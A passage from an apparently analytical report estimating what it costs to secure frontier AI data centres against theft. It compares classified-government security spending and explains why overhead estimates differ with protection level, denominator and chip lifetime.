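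This supports part of the ranking for AI sites. In the classified system, where the secret is information, protecting computers cost two and a half times as much as physical security. At NNSA, whose most dangerous assets are physical objects, the main security program costs nearly three times as much as cybersecurity. An AI developer should resemble the classified system more than the nuclear plants. However, ISOO's computer figure covers protecting and maintaining systems, not output lost to slower machines, so it can't be used to estimate that loss.

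ISOO's $18.39 billion total does not yield a percentage for AI either, because the report does not give the cost of the work that classification protects. Using the defense budget as the denominator would count ships, fuel and pensions, and would leave out intelligence programs unless they were added separately.

The data are also weak. ISOO found that nobody could audit or reconstruct the agencies' figures, and that agencies had trouble separating overlapping categories. Reported spending on security management rose by 28 percent in one year, which could reflect changes in reporting as much as real growth. In a letter to the president, ISOO (2020) called for better ways to collect data on the whole system. ClearanceJobs, a site for people with security clearances, still describes the cost figures as volatile in its article on the report for 2024. The 2017 total is good enough to show that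 protecting secrets costs the government billions, and that computers are the largest part, but not to calibrate an estimate for AI.

### Why estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the level of protection. On the central inputs, hardening a tenth of a site adds 6 percent and hardening all of it adds 25 percent, so estimates that use the same prices can still differ about fourfold. Who has to pay could also depend on the law. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compare four ways to raise security standards. They expect binding government rules to protect best against states and to impose the highest costs on industry, because the rules would apply to every developer of high-risk models. A voluntary certificate would probably have laxer requirements to attract companies. They rate the burdens only in words, but their comparison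 shows why a figure for "securing frontier AI" means little unless readers know which standard it covers and which companies have to meet it.

Estimates also count different things. Under the central inputs, a new SL5 site with the useful output of an ordinary gigawatt would cost about $54 billion to build and equip, versus $44 billion without the added security. Nevo's "tens of billions" fits the whole $54 billion, of which security is about $10 billion. Including monitoring adds 9 or 10 percentage points to the yearly overhead. Aschenbrenner's 10 percent slowdown refers to the pace of research, so it isn't comparable with either total.

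The overhead percentage also depends on the denominator. The central estimate of $2.1 billion a year is 25 percent of one site's bill, 12 percent of what a developer with 2 gigawatts spends on computing, and 0.3 percent of the capital spending that four cloud companies planned for 2026. The assumed life of the chips changes both the percentage and the dollar cost. With a three-year life, Epoch AI's yearly bill rises to $13 billion and the overhead is $2.8 billion, or 21 percent. With a seven-year life, the bill falls to $7 billion and the overhead is $1.9 billion, or 27 percent. A shorter life raises the dollar cost because lost time costs more when the chips cost more per year, but it lowers the percentage because the building and staff cost the same as before.

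Using the wrong denominator can change the total more than any of this. If monitoring really took a fifth of a computing cluster, as eWeek wrote, the same work would need 25 percent more chips, and the central total would be 55 percent instead of 34 percent.

The remaining differences come from missing measurements, so more careful definitions won't resolve them. Nobody has published the slowdown from encrypting a training run across thousands of chips, the time that chips spend idle behind an air gap, or the price of shielding a hall that draws hundreds of megawatts. The encryption slowdown would be the most useful to measure, because it accounts for the widest range in the totals. A developer could measure it fairly cheaply by running the same job for one day with encryption and one day without, which would cost about $5 million on a tenth of a one-gigawatt site.
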